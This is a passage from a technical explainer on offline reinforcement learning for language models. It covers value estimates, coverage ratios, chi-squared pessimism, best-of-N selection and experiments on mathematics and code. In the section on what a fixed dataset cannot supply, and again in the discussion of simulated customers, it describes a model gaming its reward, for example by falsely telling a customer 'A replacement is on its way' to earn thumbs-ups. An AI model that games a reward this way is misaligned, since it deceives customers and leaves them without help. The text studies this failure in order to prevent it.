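$$\hat V(x)=\eta\ln\left(\frac1K\sum_{i=1}^{K}e^{r(x,y_i)/\eta}\right).$$

Training then keeps this value fixed and minimises the squared error in the equation for complete responses. Because the value can't change to match a single logged reward, the model can learn from even one response produced by another source.

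The estimate can still be poor for hard problems, because it is 0 whenever none of the samples succeeds. With 24 samples, this happens 29% of the time if the reference model's success rate is 5%. At $\eta=0.1$, the target for a correct solution is then about 22,000 times its reference probability, instead of about 20 times.

Cheng and colleagues trained two Qwen3 models on 16,254 mathematics problems. For each problem, the fixed data contained two correct solutions and one incorrect solution by a 32-billion-parameter model, as well as the reference model's own 24 responses. This is the average accuracy on four benchmarks, with 32 attempts per problem:

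| Training data | Method | Qwen3-1.7B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed | Supervised fine-tuning | 36.8% | 61.5% |
| Fixed | DPO | 37.0% | 61.9% |
| Fixed | CBPO | 38.3% | 62.7% |
| New responses, latest only | CBPO | 41.8% | 68.5% |
| New responses, old ones kept | TBRM | 42.3% | 69.2% |
| New responses, old ones kept | CBPO | 42.7% | 69.3% |
| Fixed data and new responses | CBPO | 44.6% | 72.8% |

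On fixed data, CBPO beat supervised fine-tuning by 1.5 points with the smaller model and 1.2 with the larger one. Part of this lead may come from the extra data, since supervised fine-tuning used only the larger model's correct solutions. Adding new responses during training made a much larger difference.

Further experiments with the smaller model used fixed and new data together. Estimating the starting value from 32 reference responses instead of 8, with the training texts unchanged, raised accuracy from 42.4% to 45.3%. With three outside solutions per problem, accuracy was highest when one was wrong (44.6%), compared with 43.5% when all three were correct and 43.2% when two were wrong.

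Most recent work on training with older data still does not use learned values. *LLMs Can Learn to Reason Via Off-Policy RL* (2026) reports that a simple method that reuses earlier responses matches or beats GRPO at competition mathematics and coding. Its suggestions for future work include training value functions on such data to improve credit assignment, and adding human-written text.

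## What a fixed dataset cannot supply

Suppose a customer of the invented shop writes that a new lamp won't light, and a model trained on the shop's chat logs has to reply. The value network might rate "Congratulations" as the best opening, even though no operator ever used it. The model might write "A replacement is on its way", which earns a thumbs-up whether or not anyone sends a lamp. Or it might never ask whether the bulb is screwed in tightly, because no operator asked that. All three failures leave the customer without a working lamp, but their causes and remedies differ.

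"Congratulations" has a wrong value because nobody tested it. As with "Gloriously" in the soup example, optimisation favours such overestimates, and stronger guidance gives them more influence. The output often looks odd, like the 30-token replies from Jaques and colleagues' chatbot. The remedy is either to keep the policy near text with known rewards or to collect rewards for some of the text it now writes.

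The false promise comes from a reward that mismeasures what the shop wants. The value estimate is accurate, because the reply does earn thumbs-ups. As optimisation gets stronger, the model makes the promise more often, and the reward rises while customers fare worse. This error is harder to notice because the text reads well. More logs or new replies don't help if they are scored with the same button. The shop needs a better reward, such as whether the customer had to write again within a week.

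The question about the bulb is good behaviour that the data don't contain. This gap exists before optimisation, but optimisation moves probability towards the best logged replies, so a question that the reference model might have asked occasionally becomes rarer, both in the model's output and in later logs. The output is competent but never gets past a certain level. Caution doesn't help, because someone has to write the question, or the model has to try it and receive a reward.

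A small batch of new replies can help distinguish these errors. If the replies receive less reward than the value network predicted, its estimates are wrong. If the rewards match the predictions but careful readers dislike the replies, the reward is wrong. If the rewards match and readers find the replies merely adequate, the log probably contains nothing better.

### Coverage as a ratio

*Coverage* describes how well the logged data include the texts that the improved policy would produce. Formally, it is a bound on the ratio between the target policy's probabilities and the behaviour policy's. Two versions are common:

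$$C_\infty=\max_y\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\mu(y\mid x)},\qquad C=\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\left[\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\mu(y\mid x)}\right].$$

$C_\infty$ is the largest ratio for any text, and $C$ is the average ratio over the texts that the target policy writes. Lower numbers mean better coverage. Both are 1 for a policy that copies the log, and both are infinite for one that sometimes writes a text the behaviour policy could never have written. For the soup log:

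| Target policy | Average score | C | C∞ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copying the log | 3.5 | 1 | 1 |
| Keeping scores of 6 or more | 6.8 | 2.1 | 2.1 |
| Exponential weighting, η = 3 | 7.3 | 2.6 | 4.5 |
| Always "Surprisingly smoky" | 10 | 10 | 10 |

$C$ limits how much an error in the estimated reward $\hat r$ can grow when the policy changes. Let $\varepsilon$ be the root-mean-square error on logged text. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality,

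$$\mathbb{E}_\pi\big[|\hat r-r|\big]=\mathbb{E}_\mu\left[\frac{\pi}{\mu}\,|\hat r-r|\right]\le\sqrt{\mathbb{E}_\mu\left[\Big(\frac{\pi}{\mu}\Big)^2\right]}\;\varepsilon=\varepsilon\sqrt C.$$

If the estimated soup scores have an error of 0.5 points on the logged data, the error for a policy that always writes "Surprisingly smoky" is at most 1.6 points. The error is 1.6 points if the estimates are wrong only about this description.

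The bound quickly becomes useless as texts get longer. If each of 100 tokens is typically 10% more probable under the target policy, $C$ is about 14,000, as in the importance-weight example. With an error of 0.01 on logged text, the bound then allows an error of 1.2 on a reward between 0 and 1. Steered models often do better than this because networks generalise between similar texts and the worst case rarely occurs.

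### Pessimism and the chi-squared penalty

A learner can respond to poor coverage with *pessimism*, which means ranking choices by a low but plausible estimate of their value. Suppose one reply earned 280 thumbs-ups in 400 uses and another earned four in four. Their simple estimates are 70% and 100%, but subtracting $1/\sqrt n$, where $n$ is the number of uses, lowers them to 65% and 50%, so the learner picks the first reply. The second may still be better, in which case the learner has chosen wrongly.

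Huang, Zhan and colleagues (2024) explain in *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization* that a pessimistic learner can compete with every policy that the data cover well, even if the data cover the other candidates badly. Without pessimism, an error about any candidate policy can mislead the learner, so its guarantee requires data that cover all the candidates.

No one can count uses for every possible reply, so language models need a penalty that grows with uncertainty. A KL penalty grows too slowly. A policy that always writes one response, to which the reference model gives a probability of one in a million, has a KL divergence of only 13.8, but its $C$ is a million. The *chi-squared divergence*, which is $(C-1)/2$, tracks the error bound directly. The new objective is

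$$\mathbb{E}_\pi[\hat r]-\frac{\eta}{2}\,(C-1),$$

where $\eta$ now prices chi-squared divergence and $C$ compares $\pi$ with $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, because Huang and colleagues assume that the reference model wrote the data. The best policy is

$$\pi(y\mid x)=\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,\max\!\left(\frac{\hat r(x,y)-\lambda}{\eta},\,0\right),$$

with $\lambda$ chosen so that the probabilities add up to 1. A response's probability rises in proportion to its reward above $\lambda$, instead of exponentially. For rewards between 0 and 1 and $\eta=0.1$, this policy makes no response more than 11 times as probable as before. A KL penalty allows a factor of up to 22,000.

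Huang and colleagues give an example that shows the difference. With a log of 100 pairs, it works out as follows. The reference model writes a usual response half the time, and its reward is 0.5. Each of two rare responses has a probability of 0.5%, and one of them is worth 1 and the other 0. Everything else is worth 0. About 13% of such logs contain neither rare response, so nothing in the data shows which one is good. Suppose the learned reward has them the wrong way round:

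| Policy | Usual response | Overrated response | True expected reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 50% | 0.5% | 0.26 |
| KL penalty, η = 0.1 | 40% | 60% | 0.20 |
| Chi-squared penalty, η = 0.1 | 97% | 3% | 0.48 |

The KL policy does worse than the reference model and makes the usual response less likely, even though that response is in the log and has a decent reward. Researchers have seen that DPO can also lower the probabilities of preferred and rejected responses together. A KL weight of about 0.22 would raise the true reward to 0.42, so this example alone doesn't rule out a well-chosen KL penalty. Huang and colleagues use a more elaborate example to prove that no KL weight gives a comparable guarantee in general.

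Chi-squared preference optimisation (χPO) replaces the logarithm of the ratio $\rho=\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}}$ in DPO with $\rho+\ln\rho$ and clips the resulting difference between the two responses. The added $\rho$ supplies the chi-squared penalty. The logarithm remains because a pure chi-squared penalty can set a response's probability to exactly zero, which breaks the derivation of DPO's loss.

They tested both methods on summaries of Reddit posts with a 1-billion-parameter model. These are win rates against a fixed baseline, as judged by GPT-4o:

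| η | Passes over the data | χPO | DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 1 | 56.5% | 55.8% |
| 0.05 | 2 | 56.1% | 50.3% |
| 0.05 | 4 | 48.0% | 38.0% |
| 0.005 | 1 | 50.6% | 14.7% |
| 0.005 | 2 | 52.8% | 3.4% |
| 0.005 | 4 | 51.6% | 0.5% |

At DPO's usual settings, in the first row, DPO and χPO perform about equally well. A bad setting worsens χPO's results much less than DPO's, which matters to someone who has only logged data and can't test several settings. Part of this difference arises because the same $\eta$ gives χPO a stronger penalty.

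The best $\eta$ depends on the coverage of the unknown best policy, and Huang and colleagues know of no way to choose $\eta$ from data. If people wrote the log, the relevant ratio is $\pi/\mu$, so staying near the reference model gives no protection where its outputs differ from what those people wrote.

### Too many drafts

Errors in a reward model can also lead to bad replies without any training. Suppose the reference model writes a good reply 20% of the time, and one time in a thousand writes a useless reply that the reward model scores above all the good ones. Best-of-N then returns a good reply 88% of the time with 10 drafts, 97% with 25, 90% with 100 and 37% with 1,000. Extra drafts help at first, but eventually they mostly make the useless reply more likely to appear.

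Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, analyse this trade-off. Leaving out constants and logarithms, and with rewards between 0 and 1, they bound the reward lost relative to a comparison policy by

$$\frac{C}{N}+\varepsilon\sqrt N.$$

As $N$ grows, the first term shrinks because a good response is more likely to be among the samples, and the second grows because selection increasingly favors responses that the reward model overrates. The best $N$ gives a loss of about $(C\varepsilon^2)^{1/3}$, which is 0.10 for $C=10$ and $\varepsilon=0.01$. They also prove that no method that samples and scores responses can guarantee a loss below roughly $\varepsilon\sqrt C$, which is 0.03 here. Best-of-N has a higher loss than this limit in general, but nearly reaches it when $C_\infty$ is also small.

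Their alternative, *inference-time pessimism*, samples from the chi-squared policy without training:

1. Draw $N$ responses from the reference model and score them.
2. Find the $\lambda$ for which the average of $\max((\hat r-\lambda)/\eta,0)$ over these responses is 1.
3. Go through a set of drafts, accepting each with a probability proportional to that quantity, and return the first one accepted.

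In the example above, where the estimated rewards are 0 for ordinary replies, 1 for good ones and 2 for the useless one, this method returns a good reply 98.5% of the time at $\eta=0.1$. Once $N$ is large enough to estimate $\lambda$, drawing more drafts does no harm, because it only adds computation and doesn't change the level of caution, which $\eta$ sets.

The experiments support the theory only in part. Huang and colleagues drew 8,192 drafts per problem from Phi-3-Mini, a small Microsoft model. On GSM8K, with the weakest of four reward models, best-of-N lowered accuracy by 5.6%, while the pessimistic method raised it by 0.9%, about the margin of error. With the largest reward model, best-of-N raised accuracy by 13.1% and the pessimistic method by 12.4%. Many of the other differences were also within the margin of error, even though the researchers tuned $\eta$ for their own method and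 left best-of-N at 8,192 drafts. They suspect that right-or-wrong answers favour best-of-N. If a policy spreads its probability over the correct answers in the same proportions as the reference model, the ratio of its probability to the reference model's is the same for each correct answer, so $C=C_\infty$.

### One reward for a whole text

A log can lack detail about rewards as well as coverage of texts. A repair chat, for example, may end with a single satisfaction score even though several turns affected that score. In *When Does Trajectory-Level Supervision Permit Efficient Offline Reinforcement Learning?*, Ren and Xie (2026) work out how much harder offline learning becomes without this detail.

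They assume that each of $H$ steps has a hidden reward between 0 and 1, and that the log records only a noisy total. Their algorithm looks for step rewards whose sums match the recorded totals, together with a value function that is consistent with those rewards and pessimistic about the current policy. It then shifts the policy towards the actions with higher values, and repeats. With $n$ logged texts and suitable function classes, the shortfall from the best policy is at most about

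$$H^2\sqrt{\frac{C_\infty}{n}},$$

so a shortfall of $\varepsilon$ requires about $H^4C_\infty/\varepsilon^2$ texts. Doubling the number of steps multiplies that by 16, or by four if we let the shortfall grow in proportion to the largest possible total.

No algorithm can improve on the dependence on $H$ and $n$. Ren and Xie prove this using tasks with deterministic transitions, only two actions and good coverage, so the difficulty comes entirely from seeing only the sum of the $H$ rewards. Recording only this total introduces one extra factor of $H$ compared with recording the reward at every step. Pairwise comparisons of texts work nearly as well as totals, apart from constants that depend on the preference model.

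This drawback doesn't apply when the only reward is a score for the finished text, because all the earlier rewards are then known to be zero and the label is the last step's reward. The result matters more for dialogues in which several turns each add to the total reward.

Learning can require far more texts if a text succeeds only when every step is right. Ren and Xie prove that the number can be on the order of $2^H$, even when the log covers each state and action well. For example, if the log's writers get each of 20 steps right half the time, about one text in a million succeeds, and the failures don't show which steps were wrong. Grading each step would solve this. Ren and Xie also identify intermediate cases where the number of texts stays manageable because the recorded outcome preserves enough information about the separate steps.

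Even the coverage condition is stricter for language models than it first appears. Ren and Xie compare how often the two policies reach each state and action. In text generation, the state is all the text written so far, so the ratio at the final token is the ratio for the whole text. In the 20-step example, it would already be about a million.

### Code models trained on old submissions

The study by Anand and colleagues shows what a fixed log can do in practice. They kept at most 20 submissions per problem from CodeNet, a public archive of programs with recorded outcomes. Each group of four contained at least one program that passed and one that failed to compile, so that the rewards always varied. These are the percentages of simple Python problems (the MBPP benchmark) that each model solved on its first attempt, at its best learning rate:

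| Model | Before training | Peak | Passes to reach the peak | After ten passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 0.5B | 0 | 48 | 4 | 2 |
| Qwen 1.5B | 13 | 54 | 2 | 0 |
| Qwen 7B | 64 | 79 | 1 | 0 |
| DeepSeek 1.3B | 56 | 57 | 5 | 57 |
| DeepSeek 6.7B | 3 | 34 | 4 | 11 |
| CodeLlama 7B | 0 | 9 | 1 | 0 |

Training was fast. Qwen 7B reached its peak after 17 minutes on one GPU, and the slowest model took under six and a half hours for all ten passes. Three of the six models solved almost nothing before training. In one published example, the untrained Qwen 0.5B repeats the question and adds unrelated words, while the trained model writes a correct function. Much of its gain may therefore have come from learning to answer in the required form. Fine-tuning on the passing programs might also have taught this, but the study doesn't test it. On APPS, a harder benchmark, the study compares its gains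 with those of CodeRL and PPOCoder, two earlier methods that train on programs the model writes. Qwen 0.5B's first-attempt score rose by 1.7, 0.3 and 0.7 points at the three levels of difficulty, while the earlier methods gained at most 1.6, 0.2 and 0.3. But the earlier methods used a different, larger model and trained on APPS itself, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of offline training.

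The collapse is easier to explain. The loss keeps lowering the probability of failed programs without limit, the problem Le Roux and colleagues described for plain REINFORCE. Anand and colleagues measured how far the score of each logged token fell below that of the model's highest-scoring token. The gap started near zero and grew, usually faster for failed programs than for passing ones. The variance of the logged tokens' log-probabilities stayed below 0.12 at the lowest learning rates, where the models barely improved, and exceeded 3,000 in two runs that collapsed. The researchers suggest stopping early when these numbers rise, but haven't tested a rule for doing so. The peaks in the table are the best of the benchmark scores taken after each training pass, so they are somewhat optimistic.

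Anand and colleagues go too far in interpreting the small initial gap as a sign that human programs are effectively on-policy for these models. A model that assigned 95% probability to each of 200 logged tokens would write the complete program about once in 28,000 attempts.

They also replaced the submissions with others for the same problems and continued training from the best checkpoint. Qwen 0.5B's score rose from 42% to 46%, and a second replacement gave 45%. The first stage had reached 48% in the main experiment, so the four-point gain could be chance. The new submissions came from the same archive, so they supplied different human programs but no feedback on the model's own mistakes.

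### Online and offline with the same preferences

To measure what new samples add, we need to hold everything else fixed. Tang, Guo and colleagues (2024) came close to this in *Understanding the performance gap between online and offline alignment algorithms*, using T5 models, which are old by current standards. They compared offline and online training with the same preference loss. The offline version trained on logged pairs. The online version trained on pairs that the current model had just written, ranked by a preference model that had been trained on the same logged pairs. The online version therefore got new text but no new human judgements. A separate preference model judged the results in place of people.

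With both online and offline training, quality first rose and then fell as the models moved away from the starting model. Online training generally produced better quality at the same KL divergence and reached a higher peak on all four datasets, although the researchers had tuned the offline version more. The differences were larger for summaries and helpfulness than for harmlessness and general chat.

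Since both versions started from the same human judgements, missing information can't fully explain the gap. Tang and colleagues tested several other explanations. Neither the diversity nor the quality of the logged responses accounted for the gap convincingly, and it remained with larger models and with a loss that didn't compare pairs. Offline training made the model better at telling good responses from bad ones, but worse at writing good ones. Offline data did help when it resembled the starting model's own output, which suggests that a model benefits most from feedback on texts it is likely to write.

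However, new samples can't correct a bad reward, and the online models also eventually declined. This problem is smaller in mathematics, where a program checks the answers. Cheng and colleagues replaced fixed data with new responses in this setting and gained 3.5 points with their smaller model and 5.8 with their larger one.

### Reusing recent samples

Training can use a response for more than one update. *LLMs Can Learn to Reason Via Off-Policy RL* tests how old the responses can be. Its method, OAPL, uses the same kind of squared error as Cheng and colleagues, but measures divergence from a recent copy of the model. That copy generates all the training responses until the next synchronisation, when the current model replaces it and the software deletes the old responses.

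The coding experiment consisted of two rounds of offline training. A 14-billion-parameter model wrote eight solutions to each problem, and the researchers dropped the problems it never solved. They trained on the rest for one pass, or about 400 updates. The improved model then wrote solutions to 4,000 of the problems, and they trained on those for four passes. On 279 programming problems, the final model matched or slightly beat DeepCoder, a model trained online from the same starting point. It used about 200,000 responses to DeepCoder's 650,000. The researchers picked the best of four checkpoints using the test problems, and they couldn't reproduce DeepCoder's published score, so the evidence that the method needs fewer responses is stronger than the evidence for any difference in accuracy.

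This is good evidence that training can use data hundreds of updates old, but not that any logged dataset would work, because a recent copy of the model wrote every response and a program scored it. By comparison, the second round of data collection for Q♯ raised accuracy by only about one point. Q♯'s first round had already trained the value network on the required quantity, whereas OAPL's second round starts from a better model and has a new target.

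In *Buffer Matters*, Wan, Wang and colleagues (2026) reuse old material more selectively. In GRPO, the model learns nothing from a problem it gets wrong every time, because all its attempts get the same reward. Their method, BAPO, stores these problems so that the current model can try them again later. It also fills gaps in each training batch with useful responses from the last three steps. They report that BAPO improved on GRPO by an average of 12.5% across mathematics, planning and geometry, and solved 40.7% of the problems that the original models consistently failed. Most of what BAPO keeps for long is problems rather than answers, so the model still has to find correct solutions that a fixed log of failures doesn't contain.

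### What logs have that new samples lack

Most of these comparisons favour new data, partly because they use tasks where new data are easy to collect. A test suite can score a million programs overnight. A new conversation with a customer takes up the customer's time, and the reward may not be known until weeks later, when the customer has either returned the lamp or kept it, whereas a log of past conversations already contains those outcomes.

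Collecting new data can also be unsafe. A half-trained model that gives advice about medicines or debts may harm the people who provide its feedback. Offline training doesn't make the final model safe, but it allows the model to be tested before the public uses it. Anand and colleagues acknowledge that the same methods also make it cheap to train a model to produce harmful text.

Using a simulated customer avoids the danger and most of the expense. But a language model in that role may continue a conversation that a real customer would abandon, or accept an explanation that a real customer would reject. A policy trained against it can learn to exploit these differences, which makes the simulator another flawed measure of what the shop wants. Logged replies come from real people, including those who misread the question or gave up halfway.

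In the tests by Cheng and colleagues, both models did best when they trained on fixed data and new responses together. Some of the fixed solutions came from a stronger model and probably contained approaches that the trained models would rarely have found themselves. Skilled operators' chats could help the shop's model in the same way, as long as it has access to the information the operators used.
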